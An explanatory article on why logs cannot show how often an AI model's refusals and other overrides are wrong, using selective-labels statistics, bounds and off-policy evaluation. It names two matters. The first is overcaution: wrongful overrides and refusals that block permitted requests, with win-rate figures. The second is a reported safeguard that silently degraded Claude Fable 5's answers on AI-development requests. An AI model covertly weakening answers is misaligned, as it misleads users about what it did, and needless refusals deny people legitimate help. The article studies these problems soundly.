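# Selective labels and the difficulty of detecting errors in AI assistant override policies

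## What is an override, and what does it leave unobserved?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude carry out most of what their users ask. An override occurs when the assistant instead refuses a request, blocks it, replaces the answer with another system's, or alters what the user asked for. Companies build overrides into their products to prevent harm, but an override can also cause harm by stopping someone from doing something they would have been glad they did. Overrides are hard to judge because each one removes the evidence that would show whether it was right. If an assistant stops a purchase, nobody learns whether the buyer would have gone through with it or how they would have felt about it afterwards.

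Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome (the "label"). The problem predates AI assistants. As *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) explains, a bank sees whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer sees how well a candidate works only after hiring them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, traces the difficulty to the data, which come from the decision system that the evaluator wants to improve. Whether a company can validate its override decisions by pooling logs and reactions from millions of users depends first on what an override keeps out of those data.

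### Forms and purposes of overrides

In a refusal, the assistant declines in words. In a block, a filter stops the request before or while the model answers. A fallback passes a flagged request to a different model, usually a weaker one. A silent alteration gives the user less than they asked for, or something different, without telling them. A restrictive default withholds certain content from an account until its owner shows that the restriction should not apply. Current products use several of these overrides. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes both blocks and fallbacks. A statement by OpenAI's Nick Turley, reproduced in Willison (2025), describes a router that can move emotional conversations to another model mid-chat. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) sets out a restrictive default for users whose age is uncertain.

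Silent alteration has also been documented. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that weakened its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and agreed to make it visible after researchers protested. A user who isn't told about an override may conclude that the model is not very good at the task, instead of realizing that its answer was altered.

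An assistant's override policy is the rule that determines which requests it overrides. Usually, a model scores each request by how likely it is to turn out badly, and the assistant overrides every request that scores above a fixed threshold. It carries out the rest as the user asked.

Overrides can protect the user or other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* calls an act paternalistic when it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and only because whoever interferes believes it will promote that person's welfare, interests or values. An assistant that stops a purchase to spare the buyer regret fits this description. A malware filter does not, because it protects the owners of other computers. Motives can also be mixed, as when a bank's assistant stops a risky investment partly to protect the customer and partly to avoid a lawsuit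 against the bank.

The distinction affects whether an override is justified much more than whether anyone can measure its success. If an assistant refuses to write code that exploits a software flaw, nobody learns whether the user would have tested their own server with it or broken into somebody else's. Likewise, nobody learns what would have happened if the stopped purchase had gone through. Overrides that protect others may be even harder to assess, because the company seldom learns how the code is used when the assistant does write it.

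An override policy can make two kinds of error. A wrongful override leaves the user worse off than if the assistant had let the request through. A missed override is a request the assistant let through that turned out badly. Both definitions need a stated standard for "worse" and "badly", and when the purpose is to protect third parties, that standard has to include harm to them.

### Two potential outcomes, of which one is seen

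The notation of potential outcomes makes the gap precise. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, trace it to Neyman's work on randomised experiments in 1923 and to Rubin's extension of it to observational studies in 1974. Let A = 1 if the assistant overrides a request and A = 0 if it lets the request through, and let Y be some outcome of interest. Each request then has two potential outcomes:

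- Y(1), the value that Y would take if the assistant overrode the request;
- Y(0), the value that Y would take if the assistant let it through.

The effect of the override on this user is Y(1) − Y(0). The records can contain only the value that corresponds to what the assistant did. Since nobody can observe both values for the same unit, nobody can observe the effect on that unit. Holland (1986) named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference*.

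Holland thought causal knowledge was still possible. Sometimes it is reasonable to assume that a unit stays the same from one trial to the next, as when someone flicks a light switch on and off and concludes that the switch controls the light. This assumption suits overrides badly because it requires that the response not depend on when the trial takes place or on what happened in the trial before, and a shopper whom an assistant has just stopped with a warning may no longer be in the same frame of mind. The alternative is to estimate an average effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], instead of an individual one, using some people to learn about Y(1) and others to learn about Y(0). For overrides, that means finding people whose requests the assistant let through and who can stand in for those whose requests it did not.

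The notation also assumes that "override" names a single treatment. Wang and colleagues stress that a treatment must be well defined, and give obesity as a classic example of one that is not. An outright refusal and a fallback to a slightly weaker model can affect the same user quite differently, so an analysis that lumps them together has no single Y(1) to estimate. The notation further assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on how others are treated. This assumption fails for vaccines, which protect the neighbours of those who receive them, and it can fail for overrides because an attacker whom the assistant refuses may get the same code from an accomplice whose request went through.

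### The intended choice and its outcome

When an assistant overrides a request, we don't observe the intended choice, meaning what the user would have done without the override, or how that choice would have turned out. A logged request is easily mistaken for the intended choice, but people don't always follow through. Some abandon full baskets at the checkout, and some ask for help with resignation letters that they never send.

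Statisticians call the intended choice the natural treatment value. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, define it as the value that a treatment would take if no intervention assigned it. In the shopping case, the "treatment" is the purchase. They explain that the intended choice tends to go unrecorded once an algorithm decides, because a person who cannot enforce a choice has little reason to state it or even think it through. Any answers the person gives may also become unreliable if they have repeatedly seen decisions go the other way. Similarly, a trial that randomly assigned treatments to 630 patients with chronic back pain did not record what their physicians would have recommended.

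The omission can be harmful because people often act on information that no dataset contains. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reanalyse an invented example about a treatment for a deadly disease. In a randomised trial, the treatment lowers the death rate among men by 28 percentage points. Data on what men choose when left to themselves show that it lowers the death rate by 70 points among those who would have chosen it and raises it by 70 points among those who would have avoided it. (The figures fit together if 70% of the men would have chosen it, since 0.7 × (−70) + 0.3 × 70 = −28.) The example is extreme, because its patients are implausibly good at avoiding whatever would kill them, but it shows that a treatment can have an average benefit that seems to strongly support giving it to all men and still gravely harm a group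 that can be identified only by what its members would have chosen.

For a stopped purchase, the two missing facts combine into three cases:

| What the user would have done without the override | How it would have turned out | The override was |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their mind and not bought | No purchase, so nothing to regret | Needless |
| Gone ahead | The user would have been glad | Wrongful |
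| Gone ahead | The user would have regretted it | Useful |

In the assistant's log the three cases look identical: a request, a score above the threshold, and a stop.

Research on bail uses a similar classification. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analyses 1,891 first court appearances in Dane County, Wisconsin, in an experiment where judges saw a computed risk score in some cases and not in others, depending on whether the case number was even or odd. Y(1) is the outcome if the judge detains the defendant, and Y(0) is the outcome if the judge releases them. A case is "preventable" if the defendant would commit a new offence only if released, "safe" if they would not offend either way, and "risky" if they would offend either way. Each label depends on both potential outcomes, but the court sees only one, so nobody can directly observe which group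 a defendant belongs to. The table above leaves out the shoppers who correspond to the "risky" group. An override doesn't help them, because they respond by buying the same thing elsewhere and then regret it.

### Regret and satisfaction

How much is missing depends partly on the outcome the evaluator picks. If the assistant stops a purchase, regret over that purchase is undefined rather than unrecorded. Deng, Chang and Zhou (2021), in *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding*, make the same distinction in medicine between censoring, where an outcome exists but nobody recorded it, and truncation by death, where the outcome is undefined. Their data cover 1,161 patients who received one of two kinds of stem cell transplant. Whether leukaemia has returned after two years is defined only for patients who are still alive, and the survivors of one kind of transplant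 may differ from the survivors of the other.

*Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) describes two ways of making such comparisons meaningful. An analyst can restrict the comparison to people who would survive under both treatments, or can redefine the outcome to account for death. The restriction helps little with purchases, because only people who bypass the assistant would buy under both conditions. Redefining the outcome is more useful, because satisfaction three months later, on a scale from 0 to 10, has a value for everyone, whether or not they got the item they wanted.

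If the user's satisfaction is measured three months later, the records for a stopped purchase can include Y(1), the user's satisfaction without the purchase, but they still lack Y(0), the satisfaction the user would have had with it. Satisfaction is also a blunt measure, because a single purchase may have very little effect on how satisfied a person is after three months.

Outcomes that a company already collects have a similar weakness. *RAW* (2026) uses the logs of deployed models to estimate how a refusal affects whether users continue, relying on the fact that a model may answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. It also cites an analysis by Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, in which refusals on ethical grounds cut a model's win rate from 36% to 8%. Continuation and votes are available for both refused users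 and everyone else, and they are good evidence that people dislike refusals, but they don't show whether the refusals were mistaken. A user may leave in annoyance after an override that prevented a serious error, or stay after one that left them worse off.

### A running example

Our example is an invented assistant that scores every attempted purchase for how likely the user is to regret it and stops those above a threshold. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes a similar but less crude system for commerce, in which a shopping agent may buy on the user's behalf and a cheaper model checks whether the product information gives positive evidence that the item resolves the shopper's main concern. If the evidence is insufficient, a controller lets the agent do no more than ask the user to confirm.

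Over some period, the assistant's users attempt 1,000,000 purchases. The assistant stops 50,000 and lets 950,000 through, and buyers come to regret 19,000 (2%) of the purchases it lets through. The 5% stop rate is invented but plausible. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it said that under 5% of sessions triggered the model's safeguards.

A few assumptions keep the arithmetic simple. Every purchase the assistant lets through is completed, which excludes the needless overrides in the table and makes each stopped purchase either wrongful or useful. Nobody the assistant stops buys the same thing elsewhere. The records accurately show which buyers regretted their purchases. Regret is only a provisional standard of error, since people can regret a sensible purchase or stay happy with a foolish one.

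With regret as the provisional standard, a company that counted only regrets would conclude that no override ever did harm, because users can't regret a purchase they never made. An assistant that stopped all 1,000,000 purchases would have a perfect record. The company also has to count the stopped purchases that users would have been glad they made. In this example, an override is therefore wrongful if the user would not have regretted the purchase, and an override is missed if the assistant allowed a purchase that the user regretted.

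The records then show exactly 19,000 missed overrides and 931,000 purchases that the assistant let through and nobody regretted. For the stopped purchases, they show only the total of 50,000. If W of these overrides were wrongful, the other 50,000 − W were useful, and the assistant's log would be the same whether W were 500 or 49,500.

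## Why can't an assistant's own logs show how often its overrides were wrong?

Courts face the same gap when judges decide on bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty and examined whether algorithms predict better than judges do. That comparison can't be made directly when an algorithm would release someone the judge detained, because the court has no outcome to check the algorithm against.

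The released defendants are also not a random sample of all defendants, because judges released the ones they expected to return. An analyst could try to correct for this by matching each detained defendant with a released one of the same age, charge and criminal record. But the judge may have noticed something that isn't in the file, such as a family in the front row or a defendant who seemed drunk. Lakkaraju and colleagues call such facts unobservables: they influence both the decision and the outcome but are missing from the data. The detained defendant is a worse risk than their match if judges read these signals well, but may be no worse or even better if judges read them badly. The analyst can't tell which, because the signals weren't recorded for anyone.

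Each part of the bail case has a counterpart in our invented shopping assistant:

| Bail | Shopping assistant |
|---|---|
| A defendant awaiting trial | An attempted purchase |
| The judge | The override policy |
| Release | Letting the purchase through |
| Detention | Stopping the purchase |
| Failure to return, which the court sees only after release | Regret, which the company sees only after a purchase |
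| What the judge noticed and nobody wrote down | Details of the conversation that affected the score but are missing from the log |

An assistant's log can contain evidence that its override policy is too lenient, but none that it is too strict. D'Amour ran into the same problem as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning in deciding on very small loans. Where the model was stricter than the human loan officers, he could check it, because the officers had made the loan and the company knew whether the borrower had repaid. Where the model was more lenient, there was no loan and so no repayment record to check. Similarly, if our assistant's owner considers stopping another 10,000 of the purchases the assistant now lets through, the owner can look up how many of those buyers were sorry. There is no such record for the purchases the assistant now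 stops, so the owner can't check how many of those buyers would have been sorry.

### Missing for a reason

Missing data are common and often do little harm. *Finite-Sample Hausdorff Bounds and Hadamard Sensitivity for Regressions with MNAR Covariates* (2026) reviews Rubin's standard 1976 classification. Data are missing completely at random if the gaps are unrelated to any of the values, as when a server fault wipes the outcomes of a random 5% of purchases. They are missing at random if the gaps depend only on facts that the analyst has. For example, the fault might have wiped more outcomes from older accounts, but at random among accounts of the same age, so the analyst can compare accounts of the same age. Data are missing not at random if the gaps may depend on the missing values themselves, even after the analyst has accounted for everything on record. The analyst then generally can't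 tell from the observed data what the complete data would look like.

If a server fault had erased the outcomes of 50,000 purchases in our example, the company could reasonably assume that buyers regretted 2% of them, the same rate as for the others. That would mean 1,000 regretted purchases and 49,000 that nobody regretted. Applying the same rate to the 50,000 purchases the assistant stopped would imply that 49,000 of the overrides were wrongful. The company would surely object that the assistant stopped those purchases because they looked worse than the rest. That objection is reasonable, but the company would then need a different regret rate for the stopped purchases, and the log doesn't contain one.

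In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) criticise researchers for routinely assuming that data are missing at random. They accept the assumption where a known random process created the gaps, as in an ideal randomised trial. In other cases, they argue, it selects one of the possible distributions of the missing values regardless of context.

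### What the log rules out

An analyst who doesn't want to guess can ask which answers are compatible with the data. Manski, an economist, developed this approach from 1989 onwards, and the resulting ranges are called bounds. The calculation is short. As before, A = 1 stands for an override. Let Y(0) = 1 if the user regrets the purchase, or would have regretted it had the assistant let it through, and Y(0) = 0 otherwise. The regret rate if the assistant let everything through would be

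E[Y(0)] = E[Y(0) | A = 0] × P(A = 0) + E[Y(0) | A = 1] × P(A = 1).

The log supplies three of the four quantities on the right. The regret rate among purchases let through is 2%, and the shares of purchases let through and stopped are 95% and 5%. The fourth, the regret rate that the stopped purchases would have had, is unknown, so call it r. Then

E[Y(0)] = 0.02 × 0.95 + r × 0.05 = 0.019 + 0.05r.

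Since r can be anything from 0 to 1, the overall regret rate lies between 1.9% and 6.9%. Dominitz and Manski point out that the width of such an interval equals the share of cases with missing outcomes, which is 5% here.

An interval of five percentage points is narrow enough to answer some questions. For example, a company could safely conclude that its customers would not regret more than a tenth of their purchases without the assistant's help. But for the overrides themselves, every outcome is missing, so r, the proportion that were justified, could be anything from 0% to 100%. The log shows exactly 19,000 missed overrides, but the number of wrongful overrides, W = 50,000 × (1 − r), could be anything from 0 to 50,000.

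The log also doesn't show whether the policy is better than letting every purchase through. The assistant makes 19,000 + W errors with the policy and would make 19,000 + (50,000 − W) without it. Suppose that stopping a purchase someone would have been happy with is exactly as bad as letting through one they regret. The policy is then better only if W is below 25,000, and the log is consistent with values above and below that number.

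Measuring satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, instead of regret, doesn't avoid the difficulty. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) derives the general result that the interval for an average is as wide as the range of the scale multiplied by the share of missing outcomes. For our million purchases, the interval is half a point wide, which is too wide to be useful because a single purchase affects satisfaction so little.

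Collecting more records of the same kind would let the company estimate the endpoints of all these intervals more precisely, but it would not narrow the intervals. If the assistant handled ten million purchases at the same rates, it would stop 500,000 of them, and the overall regret rate would still lie between 1.9% and 6.9%. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes statistical imprecision, which comes from a limited sample, from identification problems, which persist however large the sample grows. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), identification problems can be reduced only by collecting a different and better type of data, such as data with fewer missing outcomes.

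The alternative to better data is an assumption. The table shows what several assumptions would do to the bounds.

| Assumption about the stopped purchases | Their regret rate (r) | Wrongful overrides (W) | Overall regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 0 to 50,000 | 1.9% to 6.9% |
| Users would regret them at least as often as the others | 2% to 100% | 0 to 49,000 | 2.0% to 6.9% |
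| Users would regret at least half of them | 50% to 100% | 0 to 25,000 | 4.4% to 6.9% |
| Users would regret them exactly as often as the others | 2% | 49,000 | 2.0% |

The assumption in the second row holds if the assistant's score is no worse than chance. Most people would probably grant that, but it removes only 1,000 of the 50,000 possible wrongful overrides. The assumption in the third row is much stronger, but it amounts to assuming that the policy does at least as well as letting everything through, which is what the company was trying to find out. Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility says that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. He thinks researchers have an incentive to ignore this because the scientific community rewards strong findings and the public wants simple answers. A company reporting on its own safeguards has, if anything, more reason to prefer a single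 flattering number.

### Accuracy on requests let through

The assistant can easily report an accuracy of 98%, since it in effect predicted that users would not regret the 950,000 purchases it let through, and it was right about 931,000 of them. That figure would be the same whether every override was useful or every one was wrongful. Accuracy over all million purchases, if anyone could measure it, would not reveal much either. It would be 98.1% if all the overrides were useful and still 93.1% if none were.

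Lenders call this practice the "known good-bad" approach, in which they train and test a credit model only on people who received loans. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) warn that testing a model on a different population from the one it will be used on can be highly misleading.

A medical study shows how badly testing a model only on cases with known outcomes can mislead. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms (ECGs) which emergency patients would need a blocked heart artery reopened or bypassed. Doctors can settle that only with an invasive test, so the training data covered only patients who had the test. Each model's score was how often it ranked a random patient with the outcome above a random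 patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 among tested patients, but between 0.381 and 0.478 among untested patients, which is worse than guessing.

The two groups needed different outcome measures because nobody knows the state of an untested patient's arteries. For untested patients, the researchers used major cardiac events within 30 days. This change of measure could explain part of the drop, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because models trained only on kinds of heart attack that show up clearly on an ECG still scored between 0.680 and 0.709.

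Schubert and colleagues offer a better explanation, based on factors the model can't observe. Some heart disease leaves no trace on an ECG. A doctor who sees a normal ECG will usually not order an invasive test unless something else, such as the patient's symptoms, is alarming. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore unusually likely to have hidden disease, and a model given only the ECGs learns to treat a normal one as a danger sign. This is a mistake for untested patients, for whom nothing else was alarming. The researchers also showed in a simulation that the problem can arise even if a model estimates the risk among tested patients perfectly.

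An assistant could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it stops expensive purchases late at night unless the user has explained why they want the item. The expensive late-night purchases it lets through will be unusually well considered, and few buyers will regret them. If the company trains a model to predict regret from price and time of day but leaves out the conversations, the model will rate expensive late-night purchases as safe. Its predictions will be accurate for the purchases the assistant let through but not for the ones it stopped.

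The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and to come with technical documentation. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, point out that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may overstate performance where it matters most, for instance if the people whom judges denied bail would not have reoffended. A developer could therefore supply all the required documentation and still omit the outcomes most relevant to whether the system works.

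In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that organisations should judge automated decision systems by how they change decisions and outcomes, instead of by how well they predict. One of their examples is a widely used hospital model that missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Outside researchers could count the missed cases because doctors can diagnose sepsis whether or not the model raises an alert. When an assistant stops a purchase, no one can check its decision this way, because the outcome of the purchase is never observed.

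### Filling the gap with predictions

Another possible fix is to estimate the missing outcomes and treat the estimates as data. Statisticians call this imputation. Lenders use a version called "reject inference" to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes how a decision-maker can use a model to predict the unseen outcomes and then measure the fairness of its decisions on the completed data.

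The score that made our assistant stop a purchase is already a prediction of whether the customer would have regretted it. Suppose these scores average 80%. The company fills in regret for 40,000 of the stopped purchases and satisfaction for the other 10,000, and announces that 80% of its overrides were justified. It has learned nothing about how often the overrides were wrong, because the 80% is only what the assistant predicted beforehand. If the assistant were more overconfident and its scores averaged 95%, the company would announce that 95% of its overrides were justified.

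The result can also look more precise than it is. If the company randomly fills in whether the user would have regretted each stopped purchase, with an 80% chance of regret, and repeats this many times, the number of wrongful overrides will nearly always be between about 9,800 and 10,200. That range is narrow because it reflects only the randomness of the filling-in, and the true number could still be anything from 0 to 50,000.

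Manski (2022), in *Inference with Imputed Data*, showed that as the sample grows, an estimate that includes imputed outcomes approaches the correct average if and only if the average imputed value equals the average of the missing real values. In our example, the scores of the stopped purchases would have to average exactly r. A well-made score may meet this condition or come close, but the company can't check how close without knowing r, and if it knew r it wouldn't need to impute anything.

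The company may have real evidence that its scores are accurate. For example, users may have regretted 10% of the purchases that scored 10% and 20% of those that scored 20%. But all of this evidence comes from below the threshold, so the company has to assume that the same pattern continues above it. Using a different model to fill in the missing outcomes doesn't remove this assumption if that model learned from the same purchases.

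*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how wrong the assumption can be. It covers the automated form of the problem, in which a score and a threshold determine whose outcomes anyone sees. In one example, put in terms of loans, every applicant would repay, but the lender has accepted only one group, a tenth of the population. When the lender retrains its model on that group alone, the model becomes as confident as its settings allow that the other nine-tenths would default. The example is contrived, because the model has a single parameter and can't raise its prediction for one group without lowering it for the other. A more flexible model might do better, but if it made the same mistake, the accepted cases would not correct it.

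Predictions from another source would at least not be circular. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with patients whose recovery nobody can observe because of how doctors treated them. Where the outcome is certain, it evaluates models in the usual way. Elsewhere, it evaluates them against experts' guesses about what would have happened. It describes these guesses as imperfect, and they aren't observed outcomes, but they add knowledge that didn't come from the model.

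### When decisions are too consistent

Complete records might seem to remove the unobservables that have caused much of the trouble so far. A company can record everything its assistant took into account, which no one can do for a judge. If it did, any two requests with the same record would get the same decision, and no hidden fact could explain why the assistant stopped one and let the other through.

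Standard corrections for selection look for similar cases on both sides of the decision and use those with known outcomes to stand in for the others. This requires overlap (also called positivity), meaning that every kind of case has some chance of each decision. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels, even if no unobserved factors influence the decisions. Experts decide easier cases more consistently, and if they always make the decision that hides the outcome, cases of that kind never appear in the labelled data. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. An algorithm that learns from released defendants may then have no such cases to learn from, and can only extrapolate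 from people accused of other crimes.

De-Arteaga and colleagues examined the problem using records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, which cover 83,311 referrals concerning 47,305 children. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and the data show whether the child was living outside the home within 730 days only for investigated referrals. In the real records, there were few referrals that workers would almost certainly have screened out, and a model trained on the investigated ones gave them fairly low risk scores, consistent with the workers' judgment. The researchers then altered the data so that workers confidently, and correctly, screened out a large share of the referrals. This time the model's predictions did not generalize to the screened-out referrals, and a test on investigated referrals alone did not reveal the failure. Because the researchers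 created the altered outcomes, the experiment shows that such a failure can go unnoticed, but not how often it does.

An override policy with a fixed threshold blocks every purchase that scores above it, so the company has no outcomes for such purchases. The contraction method of Lakkaraju and colleagues relies on some judges being more lenient than others, but an assistant that applies the same rule to everyone leaves no decisions made under a more lenient rule to compare with. Weighting methods, which count each observed case in inverse proportion to its chance of being observed, also fail, because that chance is zero for blocked purchases and they would have to divide by it.

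As a remedy, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose recording human experts' decision as if it were the outcome in cases where the experts almost always make the same decision. For an assistant, that would mean recording all 50,000 stopped purchases as regretted and concluding that W = 0, which is circular imputation. The researchers intend the remedy for knowledgeable experts whose consistency probably reflects expertise, and they acknowledge that it could instead reflect shared misconceptions or biases. Agreement among many judges who decide independently is some evidence that they are right, but the assistant's 50,000 stops all come from one rule, so their consistency shows only that the rule was applied.

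## Can statistical methods recover the missing outcomes from past data?

Statistical methods can sometimes recover the missing outcomes, provided that similar cases received different decisions. If one judge detained a defendant and another released several people much like them, how those people behaved is evidence about the detained defendant. Likewise, if an assistant stopped one purchase but allowed others that looked just as risky, the outcomes of the allowed purchases are evidence about the stopped one. Such differences can arise because several people make the decisions, because the decision rule involves chance, or because the rule changes. Without any of these, an analyst has to rely on assumptions or somebody's judgement.

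### Lenient and strict judges

Some judges release many more defendants than others, and courts often assign cases to them roughly at random. A lenient judge's records therefore include people whom a stricter judge would have detained, along with how they behaved after release. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses such records in a method called contraction, which compares an algorithm with a stricter judge.

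Suppose that two judges each hear 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants. The stricter judge releases 700, of whom 84 fail to return to court. Contraction then works as follows:

1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released. The court knows how each of them behaved.
2. Have the algorithm rank these 900 by risk, and remove the riskiest until the number left matches the stricter judge's releases. Here that means removing 200.
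3. Count how many of the remaining 700 failed to return. Say it was 56.
4. Compare the failure rates. Out of 1,000 cases, the algorithm has 56 failures (5.6%) and the stricter judge has 84 (8.4%), although both released the same number of people.

The comparison is fair only if the two judges received similar cases, which random assignment makes likely. It also assumes that a released defendant would behave the same way whichever judge made the decision.

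Nobody knows how the 100 people whom the lenient judge detained would have behaved if released. An algorithm ranking all 1,000 cases might have put 40 of them among its own 700 releases. If 52 of its other 660 releases failed to return, its failure rate could be anywhere from 5.2% to 9.2% of all 1,000 cases, a range that includes the stricter judge's 8.4%. Contraction avoids the unknown outcomes by replacing those 40 people with the next-safest 40 whom the lenient judge did release. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) therefore describes contraction's estimate as a single point within the range that the data allow. The problem matters less when the lenient judge releases more people.

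*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), the best-known application, studied bail in New York City. In one policy simulation, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court. The simulation let the algorithm release some people judges had detained, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. Contraction gave them a check that did not depend on such estimates.

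These results are good evidence that judges often detain the wrong people. But contraction can only test policies stricter than the most lenient judge. It can't show how many of the people every judge detained would have come back to court, which is the question that matters for wrongful overrides.

### What several deciders can identify

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, study what an analyst can learn in general from having several judges. They treat the judge's identity as an instrumental variable, meaning a variable that affects the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. This requires that the judges differ in their standards, that the assignment of cases be unrelated to the defendants' risk once the analyst has accounted for the recorded facts, and that the judge affect what the court observes only through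 the release decision.

Let Z stand for the judge, let D = 1 if the judge releases the defendant, and let Y = 1 if a released defendant fails to return. Under one further assumption, the failure rate that all defendants with recorded facts X would have if released is

Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X).

With two judges, this is the number of extra failures under the lenient judge divided by the number of extra releases. Suppose 126 of the 900 defendants released by the lenient judge failed to return. That is 42 more failures than the stricter judge had, from 200 more releases. The formula then gives 42/200 = 21% as the failure rate if the court released everyone.

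The further assumption is that how much a defendant's release depends on the judge is uncorrelated with the defendant's risk. In the example, this means that the people whom only the lenient judge would release must be as risky, on average, as defendants in general. They are probably riskier than the people both judges release and safer than the people both detain, and these differences would cancel out only by coincidence. Chen and colleagues call the conditions for an exact answer overly strong and derive bounds for cases where the conditions fail. In the example, 126 defendants are known to have failed and the outcomes of 100 are missing, so the overall failure rate lies between 12.6% and 22.6%. The stricter judge's records alone would give 8.4% to 38.4%, which doesn't narrow the range.

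Comparisons between judges can also get the direction of an effect wrong. In an example from *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, three judges decide whether people are liable for negligence. The judge who finds the most people liable does so for 95% of negligent people and 5% of diligent ones, while the judge who finds the fewest liable does so for 55% and 45%. Being found liable raises a diligent person's chance of later negligence from 10% to 20%. Diligent people still behave better under the judge who finds the most people liable, because that judge wrongly condemns fewer of them. A researcher who assumes that a judge who is stricter overall is at least as strict with everyone might therefore conclude that being found liable improved diligent people's behavior.

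None of this works for an assistant with a single rule, which is like one judge hearing every case in the country. Z never varies, so both covariances in the formula are zero and the ratio is undefined. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Selective Confounding* (2023), which uses child placement as its example, relaxes the requirements on what the records contain, but its guarantee still requires different decision-makers and a possibility of appeal.

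Learning from experts' agreement doesn't solve this problem. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to detect such agreement when only one expert has assessed each case. The method trains a model to predict the experts' decisions, then measures whether a given prediction rests on the past decisions of many experts or only a few. An assistant's overrides would fail this test because they all come from one decider.

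### Chance in the override policy

A single decider can still produce useful variation if its decisions involve chance. This is the usual setting for off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one policy to estimate how another would perform. It relies on the propensity, the probability that the first policy takes a given action in a given case.

For wrongful overrides, the policy of interest is one that lets everything through. As before, A = 0 means that the assistant let the request through, and Y = 1 means that the user regretted the purchase. Let X stand for the recorded facts about a request, let e(X) be the probability that the assistant lets such a request through, and let m(X) be a model's prediction of regret, fitted to the purchases it did let through. With n requests, there are three standard estimates of the regret rate if everything went through:

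- inverse propensity weighting: (1/n) Σ 1(A = 0) × Y / e(X);
- outcome modelling: (1/n) Σ m(X);
- the doubly robust estimator: (1/n) Σ [m(X) + 1(A = 0) × (Y − m(X)) / e(X)].

The term 1(A = 0) equals 1 for a request the assistant let through and 0 for one it overrode. Weighting makes each observed case also represent similar cases whose outcomes nobody observed. Outcome modelling predicts the outcome of every case, so errors in the model can make the estimate wrong. The doubly robust estimator starts with these predictions and corrects them using weighted prediction errors. It gives the right answer in large samples if either the propensities or the predictions are right.

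All of these methods assume that X includes everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. A company with complete logs can defend this assumption more easily than a court can. Coston and colleagues also make it in their work on credit scoring, where they found that extrapolating with an outcome model can produce smaller disparities between groups than reweighting.

Suppose an assistant decided partly by lot, with the following results for its 3,000 riskiest purchases:

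| Risk score | Attempts | Chance of being let through | Let through | Regretted | Weight | Estimated regrets if all went through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| High | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Very high | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | Unknown | None | Unknown |

Users regretted 140 of the 600 purchases that went through, or 23%. This understates the risk because few of the high-scoring purchases went through. Weighting corrects for this and gives an estimate of 600 regrets in 2,000 purchases, or 30%, for the medium and high groups together. The weighted estimate is less stable, however, because each regret in the high group counts ten times. If five more buyers in that group had regretted their purchases, the estimate would have risen from 600 regrets to 650.

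The doubly robust estimator reaches the same estimate by correcting the model's predictions. Suppose the model predicts a regret rate of 30% in the high group, or 300 regrets. Among the 100 purchases that went through, it predicted 30 regrets, but there were 40. The estimator multiplies the shortfall of 10 by the weight of 10 and adds the result to the original prediction, for a total of 400.

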